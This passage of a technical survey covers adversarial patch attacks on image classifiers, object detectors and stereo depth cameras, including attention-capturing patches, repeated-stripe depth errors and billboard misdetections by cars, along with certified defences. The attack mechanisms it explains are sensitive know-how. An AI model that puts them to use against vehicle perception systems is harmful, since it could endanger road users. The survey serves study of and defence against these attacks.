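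Brendel and Bethge then measured how closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets. In a BagNet, widely separated parts of an image contribute independently, so an image of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. They blanked out squares of an image one at a time and added up the changes in the logit, then compared that sum with the change from blanking out all the squares together. For VGG-16, they found few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also scored 79.4% on images scrambled into textures, compared with 90.1% on the originals.

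VGG-16 labelled the banana photograph "toaster" in 2017. If it mostly adds up local evidence, an intact banana elsewhere in the picture would do little to weaken the evidence from the patch. This is an inference, since Brendel and Bethge did not test adversarial patches. It applies less to newer designs, because distant parts of the image interacted more in deeper, more accurate networks such as ResNet-152.

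In another experiment relevant to the limit in the worked example, they replaced every local score in the 33-pixel BagNet with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a well-chosen threshold, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. To recognise ordinary photographs, the network therefore hardly needed the very large scores that a patch depends on. Later defences build on this. *PatchGuard* (2020), for example, uses small receptive fields so that a patch has to produce abnormally high values in a few places, where the defence can find and mask them.

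### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers combine information differently. They divide the image into squares, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each square into a token, which is a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide produces 196 tokens. In each attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token, all of them lists of numbers. Token i is then updated with a weighted average of all the values, in which token j has the weight

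aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k a key and d the length of each. This is the softmax function again, so the weights add up to 1.

If all 196 attention scores qᵢ · kⱼ / √d are 0, every token has a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's score rises to 10 and the others stay at 0, its weight becomes 22,026/(22,026 + 195), or 99.1%. A patch can therefore increase its own share under attention, and limiting only the size of the values would not prevent that. Average pooling fixes a patch's share, so the patch needs very large features to dominate the average.

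A token can dominate the whole image only if its key scores highly with nearly every query. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains that in some attention layers, the queries form one tight cluster and the keys form another, far away, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for almost all of them. In simulations, the attack needed smaller changes when the query and key weights were larger, when there were more queries and keys, and when the average input to the layer was further from zero. Trained networks tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, a measure of how strongly the query and key weights amplify their input rose from 0.8 before training to 61 afterwards.

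Ordinary attacks tend to miss this weakness because they follow gradients. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attack that directly increases the match between the patch's key and the queries, before the softmax flattens the gradient.

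The tests used white-box patches of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where each patch filled exactly one token. The attention term in this table targets the query of the class token, an extra token in which the network combines evidence for its label. DeiT is a variant of the vision transformer.

| Network | Patch's share of image | Accuracy without patch | Ordinary patch | With attention term |
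|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The transformers were much easier to fool than ResNet-50. However, the ordinary patches already caused most of the errors, so these figures do not establish that captured attention was the main cause. The figures also count any wrong label and do not measure confidence.

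### Conflicting comparisons with convolutional networks

Several earlier studies had found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, showed that which type is more robust depends on the kind of change made to the image. They altered a single 16 × 16 pixel square in each of 2,500 ImageNet images, choosing the square the network relied on most, and varied how much they could change within it. The table compares two networks of similar size.

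| Permitted change within one square | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8/255 in every pixel | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| Up to 32/255 in every pixel | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| Up to 128/255 in every pixel | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Any change to any pixel | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Any change to about 25 pixels | 69.0% | 57.0% |

The transformer was more robust to weak or sparse changes and less robust to strong changes that filled the square. An adversarial patch is a strong change that fills its region, so earlier findings about faint noise are weak evidence about patches.

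The patch's location also matters. With an ordinary loss, Fu and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.6% when they chose the square at random and to 24.0% when they chose the most sensitive square. For DeiT-S, the choice made little difference (7.4% against 6.3%). Lovisotto and colleagues noted that a patch in the centre could affect a convolutional network more than a patch in the corner, so their corner test probably exaggerates the gap.

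The gap can also nearly disappear in larger networks. When an attack using an ordinary loss altered only the most damaging square, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding an attention term to the loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared adversarial patches with natural corruption of single squares. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), the study found that transformers generally withstood natural corruption but were more vulnerable than comparable convolutional networks to adversarial patches. Shifting the patch by a single pixel could sharply reduce the attack's success rate, because the patch no longer lined up with the squares that the network turns into tokens.

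This weakness matters outside the laboratory, since a sticker seen from a moving camera will rarely line up with that grid. An attacker could include misaligned positions in the optimisation, as with EOT. But the very low accuracies in the two tables come from patches fitted to one image and one aligned square, so they are evidence of a vulnerability but not of repeatable errors. The comparison also doesn't mean that convolutional networks are safe. *SpaNN* (2025), which proposes a way to detect patches, still describes state-of-the-art convolutional classifiers and detectors as vulnerable to them.

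### Patches as concentrated evidence for a class

Averaging and attention explain how a small region can strongly influence the output, but not why the network treats a strange pattern as evidence for "toaster".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the correct label well in ordinary images but that small changes can easily alter. People either do not notice these patterns or cannot make sense of them. Training a network only for accuracy does not prevent it from using them.

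In their main test, the researchers altered each training image so that an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label, then treated that label as correct. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images, and it performed well on unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In a second experiment, they removed non-robust features from the training images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that the resulting networks were less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on natural images.

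This would explain black-box transfer, because different networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same useful features. But it does not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

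Ilyas and colleagues studied slight changes to whole images, so applying their explanation to visible patches is an inference. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues provide some support for it in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They used an image generator to produce visible adversarial patterns that people could interpret, and used these patterns to predict which features a network wrongly associated with which classes. They tested the predictions by pasting one natural image into another, which could produce the intended wrong label. The pasted image contained no optimised pixels, so the network must have treated its ordinary content as evidence for the wrong class.

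Written words can also decide the output. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) shows a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% confidence and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and some of its units respond both to a picture of a thing and to its name. OpenAI linked the vulnerability to this ability to generalise between literal and symbolic versions of a concept.

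The evidence does not have to name the wrong class. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a picture of a poodle that CLIP labelled a piggy bank after the researchers added dollar signs. The dollar signs activated a unit associated with finance. A network that could not read would presumably ignore the word "iPod", so what counts as concentrated evidence depends on what a network has learned.

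### An answer to the viewpoint puzzle

The idea of class evidence may also explain why a network's errors would be consistent across many distances and angles, a question Lu and colleagues raised in 2017.

A small region can decide the whole output partly because convolutional networks apply the same weights everywhere in the image. If a patch moves by one full step of the final grid, its features move by one position and the average over the grid stays almost the same, whether or not the label is correct. The small differences come from effects at the edges of the patch and the image.

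A network has to learn through training to handle changes of size and angle. If it recognises toasters from many viewpoints, it must have learned features that stay recognisable as the view changes. If a patch contains the same features, the network should detect them from many viewpoints too, so the training that makes its correct answers consistent also makes the error consistent. Lu and colleagues wanted compelling evidence for this explanation.

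The 3D-printed turtle fits this inference. The network labelled it "revolver" and "holster" as well as "rifle", which suggests that its shell carried features shared by these related classes. The inference also explains how an accurate classifier can make such systematic errors. Ordinary test photographs almost never contain the pattern, so the errors barely affect measured accuracy.

However, patches do not automatically survive a change of view. Those that Karmon and colleagues fitted to one image and one position failed after a shift of one pixel. They may have relied on details closer to the "bugs" described above, whereas optimising over many scenes and views would favour features that the network recognises everywhere. This is an interpretation, which researchers could test directly by training otherwise identical networks on narrow and wide ranges of views, then comparing how well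 patches survive a change of view in each.

### Effects on objects elsewhere in the image

A detector's prediction for one part of an image can depend on pixels well outside the object, through large receptive fields or attention. An attacker can exploit that dependence to change the detector's other labels with a patch, although Brown and colleagues had expected those labels to stay the same.

Lee and Kolter cut YOLOv3's score from 55.4 to 13.8 with a patch that used a different objective from the older DPatch method. YOLOv3, like YOLO v2, predicts boxes from a grid of cells. DPatch centred all its target boxes on the patch, so a single cell dominated the loss. Once the detector recognised the patch, the attack gained little from disturbing other predictions. Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects. Every cell that overlapped a real object then counted towards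 the loss, which was greatest when the detector missed all of those objects.

Their patches were 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416 × 416 image, or about 4% to 8% of the area. The optimisation did not cause all of the damage. DPatch reduced the score to 39.6 when restricted to valid colours, and Lee and Kolter describe it as only marginally better than a random image. An ordinary picture of the same size would therefore cause perhaps a third of the loss, partly because a patch at a random location sometimes covers an object. Some of the fall may also come from false detections rather than missed objects.

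The webcam demonstration gives more direct evidence that a patch can make distant objects disappear. The printed patch suppressed detections of moving objects as long as the patch stayed still. When it was at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those the detector was most confident about. The bell-shaped pattern of influence would predict a weaker effect at a distance, although the researchers did not trace the cause inside the network.

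Printed patches do not always fool object detectors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches in desert scenes and tested detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. They found the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

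Attention gives a patch another way to affect distant objects. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector that passes the features from a convolutional network to a transformer. They placed a 64 × 64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner, aiming to make the detector report nothing. To exclude local effects, they ignored any box that lay mostly within the patch. The table gives the average precision on 100 images for four versions of DETR. A finer grid means more tokens.

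| Convolutional part of DETR | No patch | Ordinary loss | Attention loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The column for attention loss only is the best evidence that captured attention can itself cause errors. The researchers computed those patches without using the detector's output. They only increased the match between the queries in the first transformer layer and one key out of at least 625, yet detections failed across the image. With ResNet-101, adding the ordinary loss made no further difference. The result was less clear for smaller patches, since at 48 × 48 pixels the attention loss alone did no better than the ordinary loss on the two ResNet-50 versions.

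These attacks were digital and white-box, with the patch at a fixed location, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not show whether a printed patch could trigger it as the viewpoint changes.

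## Ordinary objects, wear and simple patterns compared with optimised patches, 2018 to 2026

Nearly all the patches described so far came from a search for a pattern that would make a network fail. Undesigned anomalies, such as a leaf stuck to a sign or a stop sign printed on a billboard, arise without such a search, so results on optimised patches provide only limited evidence about them. Much less research has tested undesigned anomalies directly.

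### Whether a harmful pattern exists and how often one turns up

A successful attack proves that at least one pattern makes the network give a wrong answer. To assess the risk from ordinary stickers and damage, one needs a different quantity:

P(the network is wrong), for a pattern q drawn from μ

where μ describes how often each pattern appears in front of real cameras. An attack reveals nothing about μ. A region of 32 × 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can hold about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different patterns. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them caused an error, an attacker would still have about 10⁷²⁹⁸ to choose from, but a camera that saw patterns at random would never meet one.

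Tests with ordinary patterns have the opposite limitation. If a network handles 3,000 randomly sampled stickers without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). A fleet of cars that passes a million stickers could still make hundreds of errors, and a sticker designed by an attacker might cause an error every time.

### Why random changes miss what an attacker finds

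Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explained how a classifier can withstand large random changes and still fail under small chosen ones. In their simplest model, an image is a point in n dimensions, and each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap almost completely when ε is small. The classifier chooses a class by the sign of x₁, the coordinate along the line between the centres.

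This classifier would often be wrong in two or three dimensions, but it is almost always right in many dimensions. A typical point's distance from its centre is spread over all n coordinates, with only about 1/√n in each. For n = 150,528, the size of the colour image used in earlier examples, that is about 0.0026. If ε = 0.05, nearly every point therefore lies on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 away from it.

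An attacker can cross the boundary by moving a point straight towards it, slightly further than 0.05. A random shift of length δ is spread over all n coordinates, so it changes x₁ by only about δ/√n. Even a random shift of length 2.5, fifty times the distance to the boundary, typically changes x₁ by about 0.006.

If the points are spread evenly through each ball, the model gives these bounds:

- A chosen shift of length δ > ε can flip the label of at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) of all points. For δ = 0.06, that is 99.97%.
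- A random shift of length up to δ flips the label of a random point with a probability of at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2). For δ = 2.5, that is about 1 in 4.7 million.

The model's errors are also repeatable in a sense, because all the points in a class have nearly the same x₁. A shift that carries one point well past the boundary will flip the classification of almost every other point in that class.

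To check the prediction on real networks, the researchers trained 45 small networks on CIFAR-10, one for each pair of its ten classes. They moved each image along the gradient until the label changed. This worked on 70% to nearly 100% of the correctly classified test images, depending on the pair. For each successful attack, they tried 2,000 random changes of the same length on the same image. For every pair, at most 0.26% of these images changed label under any of the 2,000. With random changes five times as long, the figure was typically below 5%. Adding random noise during training lowered accuracy and did little to prevent attacks.

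These errors were not confident, because the attack stopped almost as soon as the label changed. They were also not shown to be repeatable, because the experiment did not include other views.

The argument applies less well to stickers and leaves than to noise. It requires the length of the random shift to stay fixed as n grows. Sutton and colleagues caution that the length grows with √n if every pixel may change by a fixed amount, and the probability of an error then need not vanish. The shift caused by a sticker that covers a fixed share of the image grows in the same way. Real objects also aren't random in the theorem's sense. They have edges, colours and shapes that networks have learned to respond to, so they can affect the features far more than noise of the same length. Only experiments with ordinary objects can show how often they cause errors.

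### Objects pasted into photographs

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested five detectors by cutting an object out of one photograph, pasting it into another and moving it across the picture in small steps. They did not optimise the object or its position.

In one series of pictures, an elephant appears in different positions in a living room. The detector missed it in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions, the detector also stopped finding a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or relabelled a chair as a couch. In another picture, a pasted keyboard made the strongest of the five detectors label a hot dog a teddy bear.

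The researchers measured these side effects on 29 images. For each placement, they matched the detector's boxes with those from the original picture, ignored the pasted object, and averaged the overlap, counting a missing box as zero. The table shows how often this average fell below each of two thresholds.

| Placements included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 51.3% |
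| No original object covered at all | 4.5% | 22.4% |

If the detector loses one of the four objects in a picture, the average is still 0.75, so only large changes count at the 0.5 threshold. At 0.99, even a slight shift of one box counts.

The 4.5% is an estimate of how often an ordinary object causes errors at a distance, which a success rate for an optimised patch does not provide. It applies to random pasting, not to real streets. Pasting leaves abrupt outlines that no camera would record, and the researchers acknowledged that these may contribute to the errors. Unfamiliar combinations of objects can't be the only cause, because copying an object to another place in the same photograph also produced errors.

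Rosenfeld and colleagues traced one error to features from outside the object. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but when they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". This fits the earlier evidence that a detector's output for one place depends on a wide area around it.

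Some of these errors were confident, but they were not repeatable across positions. The confidence for the pasted object changed sharply as the object moved, and errors appeared and disappeared within a few steps. An attacker who uses expectation over transformation (EOT) selects for patterns that cause errors consistently across positions.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found errors that were more regular. It used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads, then tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The detector's misses depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Even when the added object was always a robot, the misses clustered in particular parts of the road. These errors are repeatable for a given place in a scene, but a missed object has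 no confidence score.

### Leaves, snow, graffiti and tape on signs

Naturally worn or dirty signs would make the most direct comparison with the optimised stickers of 2017, but the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, warns that a car may fail to read a sign if something covers the sign or the sensor. A writer for the car site Jalopnik once fooled a Mazda's sign-recognition system with marker pens and a misspelled sign. Neither account gives a failure rate or a confidence score, so it is unclear whether the errors were confident or repeatable. McAfee's test with a strip of tape, described later, was a deliberate attack rather than ordinary wear. The graffiti-style stickers made by Eykholt's group only looked like vandalism, because the group had optimised their colours.

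Errors caused by wear may be less confident than those caused by patches, because snow or a leaf mainly removes evidence for the correct answer, while a patch adds evidence for a wrong one. In the fruit example, with logits of 5, 2 and 0, covering part of the apple might lower its logit to 3. The network would still answer "apple", but with 71% confidence instead of 95%. Graffiti can also add shapes, so this is only a tendency.

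A useful experiment would be to drive the same car past the same sign under three conditions: clean, with optimised stickers, and with plain stickers of the same size in the same places. Comparing the car's responses to the two kinds of sticker would show how much of the effect depends on optimisation.

### Pictures that production cars mistook for real objects

Billboards and clothing provide better evidence of repeated errors. In April 2021, a Tesla owner posted that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, reminding drivers to stop for school buses. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes his video of the car stopping for it. Levin writes in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that the car always came to a full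 stop in the same spot.

The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records a similar case, in which Jason Carr, who makes online videos, used a T-shirt printed with a stop sign to stop Waymo's driverless taxis. CarExpert, an Australian car site, reported that several vehicles stopped, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt is the more informative control because Carr was still standing there. Some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian in the road, so he repeated the test from the footpath. The behaviour was repeatable, but it may not have been an error. According to Carscoops, Carr suggested that the car may have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, in which case stopping would be sensible.

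Other reports vary in how well they show repetition:

- A low, yellow moon registered as a traffic light over and over as a Tesla drove along a highway, in a video described by Levin.
- A Tesla on Autopilot kept stopping because of a radio presenter's picture on a bus, which it apparently detected as a pedestrian, according to the Australian technology site EFTM (2020).
- Red lettering on a flag led a Tesla to report a traffic light, according to Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*.
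- A Tesla slowed for a Burger King sign and then carried on, so the error didn't last even for one approach, as Levin reports.
- A Li Auto L9, a Chinese SUV, braked sharply at just under 50 mph as it passed beneath a billboard showing vans. The Autopian reports that this apparently led to a rear-end collision. The owner blamed the billboard, but it happened once and the cause rests on the owner's account.

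None of these reports gives a confidence score. The braking implies only that the detection passed whatever checks the car's software applied.

In most of these cases the picture resembled the object. Jalopnik's writer was impressed that the Tesla had recognised the stop sign on an unlit billboard. The network identified the sign correctly, but the system did not register that it was part of an advertisement. Such pictures contain the same kind of concentrated class evidence as a patch, without any optimisation. In the 2017 test, a photograph of a toaster fooled classifiers much less often than an optimised patch did, but it had to outscore everything else in the image. The results are compatible because a detector can report a printed stop sign alongside the other objects.

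The reports show that such errors happen but don't give a rate, because drivers post about the times a car brakes for a billboard and nobody counts the billboards it passes without reacting. The problem has not gone away. In November 2026, Woodard reported in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* on a study in which Tesla's software misidentified road signs.

### Runway markings that led an aircraft astray

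Painted runway markings caused a similar error in a simulated aircraft. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway using a camera on the wing. A controller steers the aircraft using these estimates. At some positions the network confused other runway markings with the centreline, so the controller steered by the wrong line and took the aircraft off the runway.

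The researchers wanted a detector that would recognise such images in advance. In a flight simulator, they calculated every starting position and heading from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds. They repeated this for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of weather. They then labelled 240,000 images as safe or unsafe and trained a second network, the anomaly detector, to tell them apart. It flagged between 90% and 97% of the unsafe images at five airports, including two not in its training data.

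The detector flagged several images in which runway markings had misled TaxiNet, without having been told to look for markings. Its training runways had no yellow lines, and it did poorly on a test runway that had them. The yellow lines also confused TaxiNet.

Gupta and colleagues also measured uncertainty in a common way, by training five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and treating disagreement between them as a warning. In some states, all five agreed on a wrong estimate, so there was no warning. TaxiNet outputs distances and angles without a probability, so this agreement is the closest equivalent to a confident error. The errors caused by markings were repeatable, because the markings stay in place and the simulated aircraft makes the same mistake whenever it starts from the same state in the same conditions. However, the paper does not link the states where all five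 versions agreed to markings, so it does not show that the marking errors were confident.

Some of the network's large errors did no harm, while some small ones built up until the aircraft left the runway. In one test, the researchers made the aircraft slow down each time the detector raised an alarm. The share of starting states that led to failure fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, so most of the failures remained.

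### Stripes and stereo depth

Repeated stripes fall between optimised patches and undesigned anomalies, because an attacker can choose them but they also occur on fences and buildings. They affect stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears further to one side in one picture than in the other, and the size of this shift, the disparity d, gives the distance:

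Z = f · B / d

where B is the distance between the lenses and f is the focal length in pixels. To find d, the software compares a small area of the left picture with areas of the right picture at different shifts, and chooses the shift with the lowest mismatch C(x, d). *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on attacks against stereo cameras, sets out why repetition is a problem. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

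C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

so several shifts match almost equally well, and only one of them gives the right distance.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between lenses as common in autonomous driving. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If stripes on the surface repeat every 10 centimetres, they repeat every 10 pixels in the picture, and the software could instead choose a disparity of 20 or 40 pixels. The surface would then appear to be 15 or 7.5 metres away.

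This error can persist as the camera approaches. If the stripes repeat every w metres on a surface facing the camera, then choosing the match one stripe too far gives an apparent distance of

Z′ = Z · B / (B + w)

With w = 0.1, the surface appears at three-quarters of its true distance, whether it is 20 metres away or 5. The geometry can therefore produce a repeatable error without optimisation over views, as long as the software keeps returning the same wrong match. If it switches between matches, the estimated distance will jump.

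In September 2026, the University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that researchers had tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and that all were vulnerable to such patterns. In one demonstration, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said that such errors "can also happen naturally". The team also developed software changes that recognise repeated patterns and prevent wrong matches.

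The announcement does not give success rates. The error is repeatable in the sense that the same weakness appeared in many systems, but this does not establish how steadily the error lasts while a car is moving. Classifier confidence does not apply because these systems output a distance instead of a probability.

The Florida team also found that a small, carefully placed pattern can be enough to cause a depth error, but earlier work suggests that not all stripes work. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, the software estimated that a small patch with a plain repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away, when it was actually 7 metres away. This is probably because the edges of a small patch, where the repetition stops, help the software find the right match. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements made the attack much stronger, and after optimising both the gaps and the texture, the researchers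 also fooled commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. A fence might have suitable gaps by chance, but these results don't show how many fences do.

Damage to one lens can cause stereo errors through a different mechanism. He and colleagues, whose work on scratched lenses appeared earlier, scratched the cover of only one lens in a commercial stereo camera. Where light formed a streak, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away when the real surface was 21 metres away. The clean second lens did not prevent the error. Because the researchers chose the scratch, the test shows that wear can cause this error, but not how often ordinary scratches do.

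## Defences that limit what one region can do, 2018 to 2026

A patch can act only through the region it covers, so the obvious defence is to find that region and remove it. Researchers proposed the first defences of this kind in 2018 and 2019. By 2020 others had shown that an attacker who knew how these defences worked could bypass them, and much of the later research has been on defences that come with a proof of robustness.

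### Finding the patch and erasing it

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested two early defences. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, uses the gradient of the loss to find the pixels that most affect the network's answer. If many of them lie close together, it blanks out that region. Local gradient smoothing, which Muzammal Naseer's group published in 2019, uses the picture itself. Brightness tends to change sharply from pixel to pixel within a patch, so the method dims the pixels where that happens:

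x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

where g(x) measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel and λ sets the strength of the dimming.

Both defences worked fairly well against ordinary patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs. Chiang and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account while optimising the patch. For gradient smoothing, they included the dimming formula in the optimisation to find patterns that would still fool the network after dimming. Watermarking was harder to include because blanking out a region is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. They applied that step when computing the network's answer, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when calculating how to alter the patch. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack.

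| Defence | Patch size in pixels | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

Erasing regions can also reduce accuracy on images without a patch. On CIFAR-10, networks with the watermarking defence correctly classified 59.3% of images with an ordinary 5 × 5 patch but only 45.3% of clean ones. The defence always removes something, and on a clean image that is often part of the object. *Jujutsu* describes a similar problem with methods that flag an image when its most influential pixels pass a fixed threshold, since the features of many harmless images pass it too.

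Newer methods still follow the same approach. *DisPatch* (2025) protects detectors by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to regenerate parts of the picture, replacing the patch with ordinary content. In its examples, one rival defence missed a patch that looked natural, and another removed only part of two patches. *DisPatch* did better on the two patterns that looked more artificial, but it has no proof of robustness, so a future adaptive attack might defeat it too.

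### Why a confidence threshold does not solve the problem

In the toaster demonstration of 2017, VGG16 gave the wrong answer with higher confidence than it had given the right one. Rejecting any answer below a certain confidence would be a simpler defence, but a threshold of 98% would have rejected "banana" and accepted "toaster".

A 90% confidence threshold would have blocked about three-fifths of the targeted errors that Karmon and colleagues caused on new images with legal pixel values. But they stopped training each patch once it reliably reached 90%, and an attacker who knew of a higher threshold could have trained the patch further. A threshold also doesn't help against hiding attacks, which leave no score to check and become easier when a detector's threshold is higher.

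### What a certificate proves

A certified defence replaces the contest between attack and defence with a proof. Let D(x) be the label that the defended classifier gives image x, and let y be the correct label. The image is certified for patches up to a stated size if

D(x′) = y for every x′ that anyone could make by pasting such a patch onto x

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. No patch within the limits can push accuracy on those test images below that figure, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The possible patterns are too numerous to check one by one, so the proof has to hold whatever the patch contains, and it therefore also covers graffiti or a leaf of the same size.

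Chiang and colleagues produced the first such proof for patches. For each possible position, they let every covered pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and calculated, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no pattern in that position can change the answer. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. Their best network for that patch size classified 47.8% of clean images correctly, and they could certify 30.3%. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

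### Voting over strips and capping the evidence

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) showed how to prove robustness to patches using only vote counts. Their classifier votes for a class based on one vertical strip of the image, with everything else blanked out. It repeats this for a strip starting at every column, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

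A patch m pixels wide can touch only m + s − 1 strips of width s. In each of them, the attacker can at worst take a vote from the correct class and give it to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if the lead is greater than

2(m + s − 1)

On CIFAR-10, with 32 strips of width 4, a patch of width 5 touches 8 strips. If "cat" beats "dog" by 25 votes to 7, the worst possible result after an attack is 17 to 15, and "cat" still wins. If the vote is 23 to 9, the attacker might turn it into 15 to 17.

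The method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images, almost twice as many as before, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Training took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor instead of 15.4. On ImageNet, where the patch measured 42 × 42 pixels, clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%. A narrow strip of an image often doesn't show enough of an object to identify it.

*PatchGuard* uses small receptive fields, so a patch can alter the evidence at only a few positions. To limit what those positions can contribute, it sets negative evidence for each class to zero, deletes the window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the rest. The window is large enough to hold everything a patch could affect.

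Suppose there are six positions and a patch can affect one. On the clean image, each position contributes 4 to "stop" and 1 to "yield". The attacker makes the patched position contribute 100 to "yield" and nothing to "stop".

| Class | Clean total | Total with patch | After deleting the largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Yield | 6 | 105 | 5 |

A smaller contribution doesn't help the attacker. If the patch adds only 1 to "yield", it no longer stands out, but *PatchGuard* still deletes one contribution of 1, and the total is again 5. Wherever the patch is placed, "yield" can't exceed 5 and "stop" can't fall below 16, so the image is certified.

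### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the defence from inside the network to the image, so the defence works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is, but it is difficult to know which mask did so.

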